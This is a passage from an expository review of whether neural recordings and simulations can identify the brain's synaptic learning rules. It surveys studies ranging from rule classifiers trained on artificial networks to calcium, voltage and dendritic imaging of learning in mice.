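Even complete knowledge of wiring and activity may not reveal how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Jonas and Kording knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record every one while the chip started up three video games.

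The researchers first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists damage parts of a brain to learn what they do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. Each of these performs a simple operation that many programs could use, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of other transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Methods that look for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock signal. None of the methods tried, including these, recovered the basic design, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

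One objection is that brains and chips are too different for the failure to mean much. Jonas and Kording agree that people should generalise cautiously, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, for example, while a brain has many types of neuron and plenty of noise.

A better reply is that the methods had little chance of succeeding in these experiments. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that tasks which isolate one operation would have been more informative. They also say that a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test. Lappalainen and colleagues began with such a hypothesis, about what the fly's circuit computes. The chip study is therefore stronger evidence against searching data for patterns without a hypothesis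 than against collecting the data. The chip's wiring map also made an exact simulation possible.

### From activity to learning

Anyone who uses a simulated circuit to study learning needs to get its activity right. In the example with neurons A and B, suppose the input synapses follow the Hebbian rule with a learning rate of 0.1. In the teacher, the synapse onto A should grow by 0.1 · 1 · 1.5 = 0.15. A researcher who relied on the student would predict 0.05, and might then reject the Hebbian rule because the real synapse grew three times as much as expected.

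Even correct activity does not identify the learning rule. With the teacher's true activity, the Hebbian rule predicts that the two synapses will grow by 0.15 and 0.05. An error-correcting rule predicts no change, because the output is already correct. Both predictions use the same wiring and activity, so choosing between them requires measuring how the synapses changed.

The fly model shows the same thing with real data. Lappalainen and colleagues set its unknown numbers by backpropagation. The fly almost certainly acquired the corresponding properties differently, through evolution, development and perhaps experience. The model still predicted much of the fly's activity correctly, so a match in activity can't show that a model and an animal reached it by the same procedure.

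## Simulated tests of whether data can identify a learning rule

The brain's learning rules are unknown, so researchers test methods for identifying them on artificial networks. They train a network with a known rule, take measurements that a neuroscientist might be able to take, and see whether those measurements reveal the rule. Identifying the rule is easier in an artificial network than in a brain, so a method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a brain, and one that passes still might not.

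### Comparing networks after training

Backpropagation needs exact copies of the forward connection strengths. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) avoided this requirement by giving networks a separate set of backward weights, and compared several rules for setting them. They used each rule to train ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

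| Rule | How it sets the backward weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Exact copies of the forward weights | 70.1% |
| Activation alignment | Adjusts them until they respond to inputs as the forward weights do | 70.0% |
| Symmetric alignment | Pulls them gradually towards the forward weights | 69.8% |
| Information alignment | Hebbian growth, with decay and a further stabilising term | 67.9% |
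| Weight mirror | Hebbian growth with decay | 64.1% |
| Feedback alignment | Random, and never changes them | Very poor |

Kunin and colleagues then tested whether recordings from trained adult animals could show which of these rules is closest to the brain's. The recordings came from V4 and IT, two areas of visual cortex, in macaques looking at images. For each network, the team used regression to predict the neurons' average responses from the activity of the network's units. The predictions were about equally accurate for all the rules that trained the network reasonably well, except feedback alignment.

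As in the earlier example with two weights, rules that solve the same task well seem to reach similar solutions. The regression may also have hidden some differences, because it could combine the network's units in whatever proportions best fit each neuron. Kunin and colleagues called the comparison an initial investigation, and a more detailed one might reveal traces of the rule that theirs missed.

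### Following networks through training

Nayebi and colleagues measured networks throughout training instead of only at the end. They compared four learning rules: stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment and information alignment. The first two are versions of backpropagation. Momentum carries part of each weight change over into the next, and Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

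To make sure that any differences came from the learning rules, the team varied the tasks, architectures and training settings. The networks learned from labelled photographs, unlabelled photographs, spoken words in background noise, or small images in ten categories. The team trained each of the 22 combinations of task and architecture 12 times under each of the four rules, with different batch sizes (the number of examples per update), starting weights and orders of examples, for a total of 1,056 training runs.

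Each run lasted for 100 passes through the training data, and the team saved the network at the start and after every five passes, giving 21 snapshots. They took three kinds of measurement from each layer:

- the weights, which correspond to synaptic strengths
- the activity of the units, which corresponds to firing rates
- the change in the layer's output when its input changed slightly, which corresponds to stimulating some neurons and recording the neurons they contact.

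They reduced these to 24 summary statistics, such as the mean, median, variance and skew. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from how the statistics changed over time. The classifiers never received the history of any single weight or unit.

Guessing would give the right rule 25 percent of the time. The best classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rarely misidentified the rule. It worked about equally well with any of the three kinds of measurement. The classifiers were less accurate at separating the two versions of backpropagation than at separating the two alternatives to it, which makes sense because both versions use the same error signals.

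A random split of the data can put one layer of a network in the training set and another in the test set, which makes the test easier. Nayebi and colleagues therefore also withheld whole architectures from training, which is like testing on a new species. Accuracy fell only slightly. It fell further when they withheld whole tasks, especially when they trained a classifier on the other tasks and tested it on networks that had learned from unlabelled photographs. This is a concern for work on the cortex, where nobody knows exactly what goal learning serves.

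The rules also differed in ways that a classifier could exploit without detecting the rule itself. In the ResNets, for example, the base learning rate was 0.125 for momentum and information alignment but 0.001 for Adam and feedback alignment, so a classifier might partly have been distinguishing fast learning from slow learning. The most convincing comparison is therefore between momentum and information alignment, which the classifiers separated easily even though both had the same base rate and reached similar accuracy on photographs.

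### Fewer snapshots, fewer units and more noise

A neuroscientist would have far less data than this, so Nayebi and colleagues removed some of it. When they kept only a few snapshots, the classifier did much better if those snapshots were spread over the whole of learning than if they were taken close together. A classifier trained on one third of the learning period also did worse on the other thirds, so an experimenter would need to know roughly how far learning had progressed.

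Nayebi and colleagues tested the effects of noise and missing units on one architecture, ResNet-18, with two rules, feedback alignment and information alignment, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. They used five noise levels, including zero, and sampled from 0.003 percent to all of the units. Activity recorded over the course of learning remained the most informative measurement across these conditions. Weights identified the rule reliably when there was very little noise, but small amounts of noise could make them unreliable. The team concluded that recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced times during learning might be enough to identify the rule.

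A small sample can work because averaging reduces noise. If each of 400 measurements has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their mean has a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05. That hardly matters if the mean activity is 1, but it is five times a mean weight of 0.01. The team added noise of the same absolute size to the weights and to the activity, although weights in networks like these are usually much smaller. That choice may account for part of the advantage of activity, and a method that measured each synapse to within a few percent could do better than the simulation implies.

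The estimate of several hundred neurons also applies only to two rules that perform very differently. Telling apart two equally successful rules could take many more. Still, it is encouraging that information alignment and backpropagation were easy to distinguish by how the network changed during learning, even though their final responses were hard to tell apart in the macaque comparison.

### When the experimenter controls the output

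The classifiers learned from examples labelled with the true rule, but no such examples exist for brains. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, avoided this problem by predicting how two kinds of learning should change neural activity.

A brain-machine interface records neural activity and uses a formula, called a decoder, to turn it into an action such as moving a cursor. Monkeys can learn to control a cursor this way. Because the experimenter wrote the decoder, they know exactly how much each neuron contributes to the cursor's movement, which nobody normally knows for movements of the body. The experimenter can also change the decoder suddenly, so that the animal has to learn again.

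Portes and colleagues simulated this with recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another. After a network had learned to reach four targets, they changed the decoder and trained it again with one of two rules:

- In supervised learning, each neuron receives its own error signal. Calculating that signal requires an estimate of how the neuron affects the cursor. A brain has no way of reading the new decoder, so its estimate will be wrong to some extent, and activity will change in a direction that reflects the mistake.
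- In reinforcement learning, each neuron's activity varies randomly, and the network strengthens whatever variations preceded a better result than expected. The only teaching signal is a single reward value. Individual changes are noisy, but on average they follow the true decoder, and the network needs no estimate of it.

To compare these predictions with data, Portes and colleagues looked at how a network's activity moves from one moment to the next. From any given state, the activity tends to move in some direction, and learning alters that direction. If ΔF_obs is the alteration observed and ΔF_pred is the alteration predicted by one of the rules, their agreement is:

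C = average of (ΔF_obs · ΔF_pred) / (|ΔF_obs| · |ΔF_pred|)

The average runs over all trials and moments. C is 1 when the observed and predicted changes always point the same way, and 0 when they are unrelated. The size of the changes cancels out, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the learning rate.

Suppose there are two neurons and the new decoder uses only the first, so its weights are (1, 0). The brain's outdated estimate of these weights is (0.6, 0.8). If activity changes in the direction (0.4, 0.3), the change's agreement with reinforcement learning is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Its agreement with supervised learning is (0.4 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.8)/0.5 = 0.96, so supervised learning explains the change better.

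The method fails when the brain's estimate is close to the true decoder, because both rules then predict nearly the same change. With an estimate of (0.99, 0.14), the two predictions would be about 8 degrees apart, so small errors in the recordings could decide the result. In simulations where the network gradually improved its estimate, supervised learning was identifiable early on but not later. Experimenters would therefore want to change the decoder substantially and analyse the first part of relearning separately.

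Strong sensory feedback about the cursor dominated the activity and made reinforcement learning look like supervised learning. The method also could not reliably identify supervised learning when the random variation in activity was confined to very few patterns.

A real experimenter would also have to infer the brain's estimate, which was known in the simulations. Portes and colleagues showed that it can be approximated from activity recorded before the decoder changes, as long as the old and new decoders aren't too similar. They assumed that only the connections within the recorded network change, whereas learning in an animal may happen in several brain areas at once.

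### Fitting a formula for the rule

Both methods choose among a few complete rules. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, instead fitted a general formula:

Δw = sum of θ_abc · xᵃ · yᵇ · wᶜ

The exponents a, b and c can each be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 terms, and each θ is a number to be estimated. The plain Hebbian rule has only one term, x · y. Mehta and colleagues tested the method on a variant called Oja's rule:

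Δw = x · y − y² · w

The second term stops the synapse from growing without limit. To recover the rule, the method starts with a guess for every θ and simulates a network that learns by that rule. It compares the simulated activity with the recorded activity, then adjusts each θ to reduce the difference. From activity alone, the method correctly found coefficients close to 1 and −1 for the two terms in Oja's rule and close to zero for the other 25. It remained accurate when only half the neurons were recorded. When many neurons were missing and the recordings were also noisy, it failed to identify the right terms.

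The recordings also have to include conditions in which the rules predict different changes. For a neuron with one input, x = 1, and output y = w, the plain Hebbian rule predicts that a weight w of 0.1 will change by 0.1, and Oja's rule predicts 0.099. When w is 1, they predict 1 and 0. Even many measurements from early in learning, when w is small, would barely separate the two rules. Mehta and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which an input is only ever 0 or 1, so no data can distinguish x from x².

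The method can also work from behaviour, with an added term r for reward. Here the team simulated animals that accepted or rejected a series of stimuli, and the method received only their choices. The results for four of the rules they tried show how misleading a good fit to behaviour can be:

| True rule | Match to synaptic weights (R²) | Match to neural activity (R²) | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|
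| x · r | 0.78 | 0.94 | 61.9% |
| x · r − 0.05w | 0.70 | 0.86 | 51.8% |
| x · r² − 0.05y | 0.96 | 0.97 | 34.4% |
| x · y · w · r − 0.05r | 0.41 | 0.51 | 84.2% |

An R² of 1 is a perfect match. The method fit behaviour best for the last rule, even though it recovered the synaptic weights least accurately for that rule. Some rules may make choices easy to predict, for instance by leading an animal to accept nearly everything. As the number of trials for the first rule increased from 30 to 1,920, the share of behaviour explained rose from 40 to 80 percent, but the match to the weights fell from 0.79 to 0.64.

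Mehta and colleagues then applied the method to 18 real flies. Each fly repeatedly chose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena, where the chance of reward for each odour changed occasionally. The model assumed the general layout of the mushroom body, with plasticity in a single layer. Adding a term that depends on the synapse's current strength improved the fit (p = 0.00005), and its coefficient was negative. This suggests that flies actively forget, with synaptic changes fading unless further rewards renew them. A model that used reward minus expected reward also fitted most flies better than one that used reward alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

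The evidence for forgetting is fairly good because it agrees with earlier experiments on fly memory, but the exact rule is much less certain. In the fitted model, reward strengthens synapses that make the fly choose an odour, whereas in the real mushroom body it weakens synapses that make the fly avoid the odour. Both changes have the same effect on the fly's choices, so nobody could have worked out from behaviour alone which synapses change or in which direction.

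### Thousands of rules that produce memory

Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory by a thousand rules*, found an extreme case of different rules leading to the same behaviour. They simulated networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that communicate by spikes. Each of the four kinds of connection, defined by the types of the sending and receiving neurons, had its own learning rule. An automated search found thousands of sets of four rules that kept the networks' activity stable.

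The search selected only for stability, yet simple forms of memory, such as responding differently to new and familiar inputs, appeared almost every time. *Memory by accident*, a follow-up paper, explains that this happens because many different settings of the weights keep a network stable, and the one it reaches depends on the inputs it has received.

For example, suppose a circuit with two synapses is stable whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, both weights start at 0.2, and only synapses with active inputs grow. The weights end at (0.8, 0.2) if the first input is active and at (0.2, 0.8) if the second is. Both circuits are stable, and each will respond more strongly to the input it has already received. The rule stores a memory without being designed to, and many other rules would do the same.

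Even the location of plasticity can be ambiguous. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* reports that a network could keep its firing rates steady through changes at any one of three kinds of connection. Changes only at connections between inhibitory neurons were not enough. Huehne (2025) points out in *Systematic analysis of meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules reveals degeneracy and fragility* that different rules often produce circuits with similar structural patterns, so the final wiring may not resolve this ambiguity.

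These results are compatible with those of Nayebi and colleagues. Confavreux and colleagues selected rules by what the networks could do, which is a very loose requirement, whereas Nayebi and colleagues' classifiers used a detailed history of how networks changed. Thousands of rules that all enable networks to detect novelty might still produce different histories. But richer data may not separate all of them. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which different rules produced similar activity throughout learning. They suspect that unlimited data would identify a unique rule, but no experiment can test this.

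A reasonable response is to look for features that all the surviving rules share. Vogels and co-workers developed a method that helps with this by filtering a large family of rules through one constraint after another. With each new measurement, researchers eliminate some rules and can see which questions remain open, instead of settling on the first rule that fits.

### When the true rule is missing from the list

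The main weakness of all these methods is that the brain's rule may not be among the candidates. A classifier trained on four rules will assign any data to one of those four. Nayebi and colleagues withheld architectures, training conditions and tasks from training, but not rules. Their results therefore show that the classifier can recognise familiar rules in unfamiliar networks, but not how it would classify data from an unfamiliar rule. The agreement score used by Portes and colleagues has a similar limit, because it is informative only when comparing one rule with another. If a third rule had produced the data, one of the two would still score higher.

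The candidate lists also leave out whole categories of learning rules. All four of Nayebi and colleagues' rules send separate error signals to different neurons. They excluded trial-and-error learning because it is too slow in large networks, and plain Hebbian learning because it is unstable. Mehta and colleagues' formula can't represent backpropagation in a network with several layers, because its only teaching signal is one reward value shared by every synapse. The two methods would give incompatible answers if applied to the same recordings from the cortex.

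Mehta and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, replacing the sum of terms with a small neural network that can approximate almost any function of x, y, w and r. But if the real rule depends on something else, such as the synapse's activity a few seconds earlier, no function of those four quantities will be right. Adding more quantities makes the search much larger. Even 27 terms whose coefficients can only be −1, 0 or 1 give 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion.

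Automated searches can now explore such spaces more widely than people could by hand. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) generates the possible terms for each layer of a network and learns a weight for each one. *Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* uses simulated evolution to find rules for different types of synapse in a realistic model of mouse visual cortex. These rules include traces of past spikes and neuromodulatory signals. Both searches look for rules that work well, which may not be the rules an animal uses, but they can supply candidates that nobody would have thought of testing.

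New candidate rules may be needed. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, no biologically plausible alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. Symmetric and activation alignment matched its accuracy on photographs, but only by giving the backward weights information that a synapse would not normally have. Kunin and colleagues suggest that neurons could estimate this information over time, though researchers had shown such a mechanism working only in small networks. If brains learn as well as backpropagation does while using only local information, they may use a rule that nobody has proposed yet.

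Brains may also use several rules together. Experiments on isolated tissue have found very different rules at different synapses. Azizpour Lindi, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) take this to suggest, in *A combination of plasticity rules underlies learning of flexible goal-directed behaviors*, that particular combinations may support learned behaviour. In simulations by Confavreux and colleagues, most rules were unstable unless others operated alongside them. Fitting one formula to every synapse in such a circuit could produce an average that describes none of the synapses.

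Every method that fits a learning rule has to assume a circuit, and a wiring map can reduce errors in that assumption. Suppose two synapses onto a neuron are always active together and each grows by 0.1, but the model includes only one of them. The whole increase in the neuron's input will be assigned to that synapse, so its estimated growth will be 0.2. A map would reveal the second synapse. Mehta and colleagues warn that maps also leave out information relevant to plasticity, so a fitted rule could still be wrong because the model is missing something.

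To test whether a classifier can detect a missing rule, researchers could train it on three rules, give it networks trained with a fourth, and check whether it rejects all three. With animal data, they could fit a rule during one task and use it to predict how activity changes during another. A poor prediction would suggest that the rule, the assumed circuit or the assumed teaching signal was wrong, and researchers would need further experiments to determine which.

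## Recordings of neurons and synapses during learning

In the simulations, measurements taken throughout learning were the best guide to the learning rule. Neuroscientists can make such measurements in living animals, but no single method records the timing of every spike across most of a brain for weeks.

### How many neurons, how fast and for how long

Electrodes pick up spikes directly. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) present a silicon probe with 1,536 recording channels, four times as many as the standard version, in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*. With two of these probes in a mouse's brain, they recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. Zanichelli and colleagues say high-density probes can record up to several thousand neurons. Electrodes give precise timing but miss the smaller voltage changes that lead up to a spike, as the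 review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* points out.

Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Light beads microscopy can record about a million in a volume of 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres, according to *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*. In larval zebrafish, calcium imaging covers nearly the whole brain. It can also follow the same cells over weeks, as Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, recording about 4,700 neurons per session and tracking about 3,950 of them. But calcium is a slow and indirect sign of firing, so spikes that come close together blur into one signal.

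Voltage imaging uses an indicator that responds directly to a neuron's voltage, so it shows both spikes and smaller voltage changes. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* describes a microscope that recorded about a quarter of the neurons in the fish's brain 200.8 times a second. Mouse brains are larger and harder to see into, so recordings there cover far fewer neurons. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports recordings of 182 neurons at 800 frames a second. *A versatile, positive-going voltage indicator that enables accessible two-photon recordings in vivo* shows how these figures change for longer or faster recordings.

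| Recording in mice | Neurons at once | Measurements per second | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium, hippocampus | About 4,700 | 10 | An hour a day for weeks |
| Voltage, visual cortex | 182 | 800 | Trials of about 8 seconds |
| Voltage, visual cortex | 10 | 250 | One hour |
| Voltage, visual cortex | 1 | 7,100 | 10 minutes |

The trade-off exists because tissue gives off a limited number of photons in a given time, and the microscope has to divide them among places and moments (*Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains*). Suppose it collects 10 million photons a second from 1,000 neurons. At 10 measurements a second, each measurement of a neuron gets 1,000 photons, and random variation in the count is about 3 percent (√1,000 / 1,000). At 1,000 measurements a second, each gets 10 photons and the variation is 32 percent. If a neuron brightened by 10 percent for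 a tenth of a second, the change would be obvious in the slow recording but lost in the noise of any single measurement in the fast one. Neither recording would reliably show a single spike, which lasts only about a millisecond, because the fast one is too noisy and the slow one averages the spike away. To reduce the variation to 3 percent at the higher speed, and so pick out single spikes, the microscope would have to watch only 10 neurons.

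The recording method therefore limits which learning rules researchers can test. Some Hebbian rules depend on which of two neurons fired a few milliseconds earlier, and calcium imaging at ten frames a second can't show that order. It is better suited to testing rules with eligibility traces that last about a second.

### Recording an animal that has already learned

Some of the largest datasets come from animals that had finished learning before recording began. The best-known is from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories recorded from 139 mice, using 699 probe insertions that reached 279 brain areas (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water.

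The headline figure of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or about 108 per probe. Most sessions used two probes, so researchers typically recorded around 200 well-isolated neurons at once. They covered the whole brain by combining recordings from many mice. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses 20 of the sessions to train a model that estimates activity in unrecorded areas. Each session covered three to seven of the eight areas the paper considers.

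By the time of the recordings, the mice were choosing correctly on 81.4 percent of trials. The data are excellent for studying how a trained brain makes this decision. But like the macaque recordings in the comparison of learning rules, they come too late to show much about how the brain learned to make it.

The mice still adjusted to changes in where the pattern was likely to appear. For a block of trials it appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, then the favoured side switched without warning, and the mice took about 5 to 10 trials to catch up. A trained network can store information about recent trials in its ongoing activity without changing any synapses, so researchers may learn little from this adjustment about how the mice originally learned the task.

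### Working back from firing rates

Recordings from a single stage can still contain evidence about learning if the animal knows some things and not others. In 2015, Lim and colleagues used this contrast to infer a learning rule from recordings of a few dozen neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen some images thousands of times and others never. *Backward reasoning the formation rules* (Senn and Sacramento, 2015) explains the method.

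Suppose five neurons respond to new images at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 spikes a second, and the rates for familiar images are 3, 6, 14, 40 and 95. If neurons keep their rank order, the neuron at 5 must have dropped to 3, the one at 40 stayed put and the one at 80 rose to 95. Lim and colleagues then estimated how much input a neuron needs to fire at each rate, which turned the changes in rate into changes in input. After correcting for feedback within the network, they attributed these to the synapses between excitatory neurons. Roughly, the result was:

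Δw = η · (y − θ) · x

Synapses weaken when the receiving neuron's firing rate is below a threshold and strengthen when it is above. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed a rule of this kind on theoretical grounds in 1982.

The result counts against the plain Hebbian rule, under which joint activity can only strengthen a synapse. It also counts against the idea that familiar images produce weaker responses mainly because inhibitory synapses adjust to keep activity steady, since the most active neurons became even more active. The rule's dependence on the sending neuron's rate x is less certain. Most neurons fire below the threshold, so the rule as first inferred would keep lowering the network's activity. To prevent this, Lim and colleagues assumed that the total excitatory strength onto each neuron stays constant, and enforced this by subtracting the average from x.

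The inferred rule also depends on the rank-order assumption. If the neuron at 40 had risen to 95 and the one at 80 had fallen to 40, the same two sets of rates would have been recorded, but the inferred rule would be wrong. Recording the same neurons as an image became familiar would show whether the assumption holds.

The more basic question of what the rule's terms stand for would remain. Senn and Sacramento point out that θ might be the dendrites' prediction of what the cell body is about to do, changing within about 10 milliseconds. In that case y − θ is a prediction error, and the same formula describes an error-correcting rule. The data fit both interpretations, so Lim and colleagues narrowed down only the rule's shape.

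### Visual cortex with and without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, investigated what drives the changes in visual cortex that accompany learning. One group of mice ran through virtual corridors with walls covered in natural textures, such as leaves or circles, and could earn water in one of the corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation in that corridor but not in the other. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never received water. A third group saw only striped walls. The team made 89 recordings in 19 mice, each covering between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons.

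A neuron counted as selective if its average responses in the two corridors differed by at least 0.3 times its typical variability. In visual areas towards the middle of the brain, many more neurons became selective after training, and the increase was similar with and without reward. The increase did not occur with striped walls, so time spent running in virtual reality could not be the cause. Unrewarded mice also developed separate patterns of activity for two different leaf textures, although no task required them to tell the textures apart.

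The rewarded mice differed in areas further forward, where some neurons became more active as the mouse approached an expected water reward and fell silent once the water arrived. Zhong and colleagues think this signal may be necessary for learning from reward.

If exposure alone prepares the visual cortex, it should speed up later learning. The team tested this in 23 more mice. Eleven spent ten days running past natural textures without reward, seven ran past stripes and five had no such preparation. All then trained with rewards for five days. The mice that had already seen the textures learned to tell the corridors apart faster, although all three groups did well by the end.

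These experiments show that the changes in the middle visual areas do not require a reward. They are weaker evidence against a smaller effect of reward, because the main comparison involved only four rewarded mice. Reward may also matter more in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) found an effect there in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, whereas Zhong and colleagues saw little change in the number of selective neurons in that area.

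Learning without reward doesn't have to follow a Hebbian rule. Engineers routinely use backpropagation to train networks without labels or rewards, for instance to predict a missing part of an image. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks trained on one such goal, telling images apart without labels, match mouse visual cortex better than networks trained to name objects. Together with the corridor experiments, this is fairly good evidence about what the mouse's visual cortex learns to do. The rule that changes its synapses could still be local, or it could use a separate error signal for each neuron. A three-factor rule is also possible, if the third signal reflects novelty or alertness instead of reward.

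### The order in which the hippocampus learned a task

Sun and colleagues recorded throughout learning, so they could compare models with how the brain changed as well as with its final state. Eleven mice ran along two virtual tracks that looked the same except for a cue near the start. The cue showed whether water would be available at a near or a far location. To do well, a mouse had to remember the cue while running through stretches of identical grey wall.

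At first, the hippocampus responded in much the same way wherever the walls looked the same. Over several sessions its responses diverged, until largely different groups of neurons were active in places that looked identical but led to different outcomes. Typically, responses to the grey stretches within a track diverged first, then the two tracks' responses to the stretch just before the far reward, and last their responses to the stretch just before the near reward.

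The team trained several models on the same sequence of sights:

| Model | How it learned | Separate patterns at the end | Same order as the mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Expectation maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking network in which only the most active neurons keep firing | Hebbian rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with competition between units | Backpropagation | Yes | No |
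| Recurrent network without such competition | Backpropagation | No | No |
| LSTM and transformer, two standard AI designs | Backpropagation | Not without extra pressure to separate them | No |

The clone-structured causal graph keeps many possible hidden states for each sight, so it can represent two identical grey walls as different places. Expectation maximisation trains the model by repeatedly estimating which hidden state the animal was probably in at each moment, then adjusting the probabilities of moving between states to fit those estimates better.

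The final patterns alone would not have shown which learning rule produced them, since a Hebbian network and some networks trained by backpropagation both reached them. Their absence would not have shown that a network used backpropagation either, because changing how the units in a recurrent network compete could make the separation appear or disappear under the same learning method. Several networks that never separated the patterns still predicted the next sight accurately, because the task did not require separation.

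The order of learning was more informative, as the simulated tests suggest it should be. It is evidence against the particular Hebbian and backpropagation networks that the team built, but not against either rule in general, because a different architecture might change the order. Expectation maximisation doesn't specify how synapses change, but Sun and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which Hebbian plasticity in a competitive network approximates it. The hippocampus could therefore follow a similar algorithm using a local rule. The synaptic changes might also have happened outside the recorded area, CA1, since it gets most of its excitatory input from CA3.

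Three trained mice later learned new pairs of cues in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair. Activity along most of the track stayed the same, and the new cues seemed to fit into the existing pattern. Like the mice that had already seen the textures, these mice learned faster because of what they had learned before. Learning from little experience in this way doesn't require an unusually efficient rule at each synapse.

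### Different rules in one neuron

All these studies inferred changes in synapses from the firing of whole neurons. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama observed the synapses directly in the motor cortex of mice as the mice learned a movement. They used two-photon imaging, a laser technique that can resolve single synapses in a living brain, with fluorescent sensors that showed when a synapse received input and when the neuron fired. They imaged the same synapses repeatedly, so they could see which ones had strengthened and what those synapses had been doing beforehand. The paper appeared in *Science* in April 2025. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns* reports its main conclusion, that neurons don't follow one set of rules.

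The neurons have basal dendrites, which spread out near the cell body, and apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain. On basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. On apical dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. In simplified form, with xₙ for the activity of the neighbours:

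Basal: Δw = η · x · y

Apical: Δw = η · x · xₙ

If a synapse and its neighbours are active while the neuron stays silent, the synapse will strengthen on an apical dendrite but not on a basal one. The team tested this difference by blocking the neurons' spikes. Strengthening diminished on the basal dendrites but continued on the apical ones. Because the experiment changed the spiking directly, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation would.

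*Your brain doesn't learn the way we thought* (Wright and Komiyama, 2025) presents these as some of the rules that the brain uses to learn. The finding is a serious problem for fitting a single formula to the cortex, because the two kinds of synapse belonged to the same cells in the same animals learning the same task. Even a perfect recording of every neuron's spikes would leave out xₙ, which depends on exactly where each input lands on the dendrite. A wiring map could supply those positions. It could also test the prediction that two synapses from one axon onto one neuron match less closely in size if one is apical and the other basal.

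Both kinds of synapse might still follow one underlying rule if they respond to the local calcium or voltage in the dendrite. The neuron's own spikes could raise that signal in some places, and neighbouring synapses could raise it in others. Researchers would then have to measure signals inside dendrites as well as spikes. The question also matters for preserved brains, because if plasticity differs between dendrites, a large synapse would mean different things depending on which dendrite it sits on. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) is a journal club on the study, held as part of a challenge to decode a memory from a static wiring map.

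Other experiments point to differences within a neuron. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after mice learned to fear a sound, the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex responded more strongly to it, but the basal dendrites did not. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* reports, from two weeks of imaging in the hippocampus, that fear learning rearranged inhibitory synapses on dendrites and stabilised those at the start of the axon, where spikes begin.

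Some synapses in the hippocampus follow another rule. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single long-lasting surge of calcium in a neuron's outer dendrites can strengthen synapses that are active within a second or more before or after it. Unlike ordinary Hebbian learning, this doesn't require repetition or simultaneous activity on both sides of the synapse. The surge seems to act as a teaching signal for one neuron, which makes it more specific than dopamine, which is broadcast to many. It is also slow enough to detect with calcium imaging.

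### Accurate predictions without a learning rule

Large recordings have helped researchers much more in predicting neural activity than in explaining how it arose. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained the shared core of an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then adapted it to other mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses passed 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the best that noise in the recordings allows. A network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

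The model also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other stimuli it had not been trained on. For neurons strongly tuned to a pattern's orientation, it typically estimated the preferred angle to within 4 degrees. The numbers the model used to describe each neuron's responses also contained some information about anatomy. A classifier using them picked the correct one of 11 cell types 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance.

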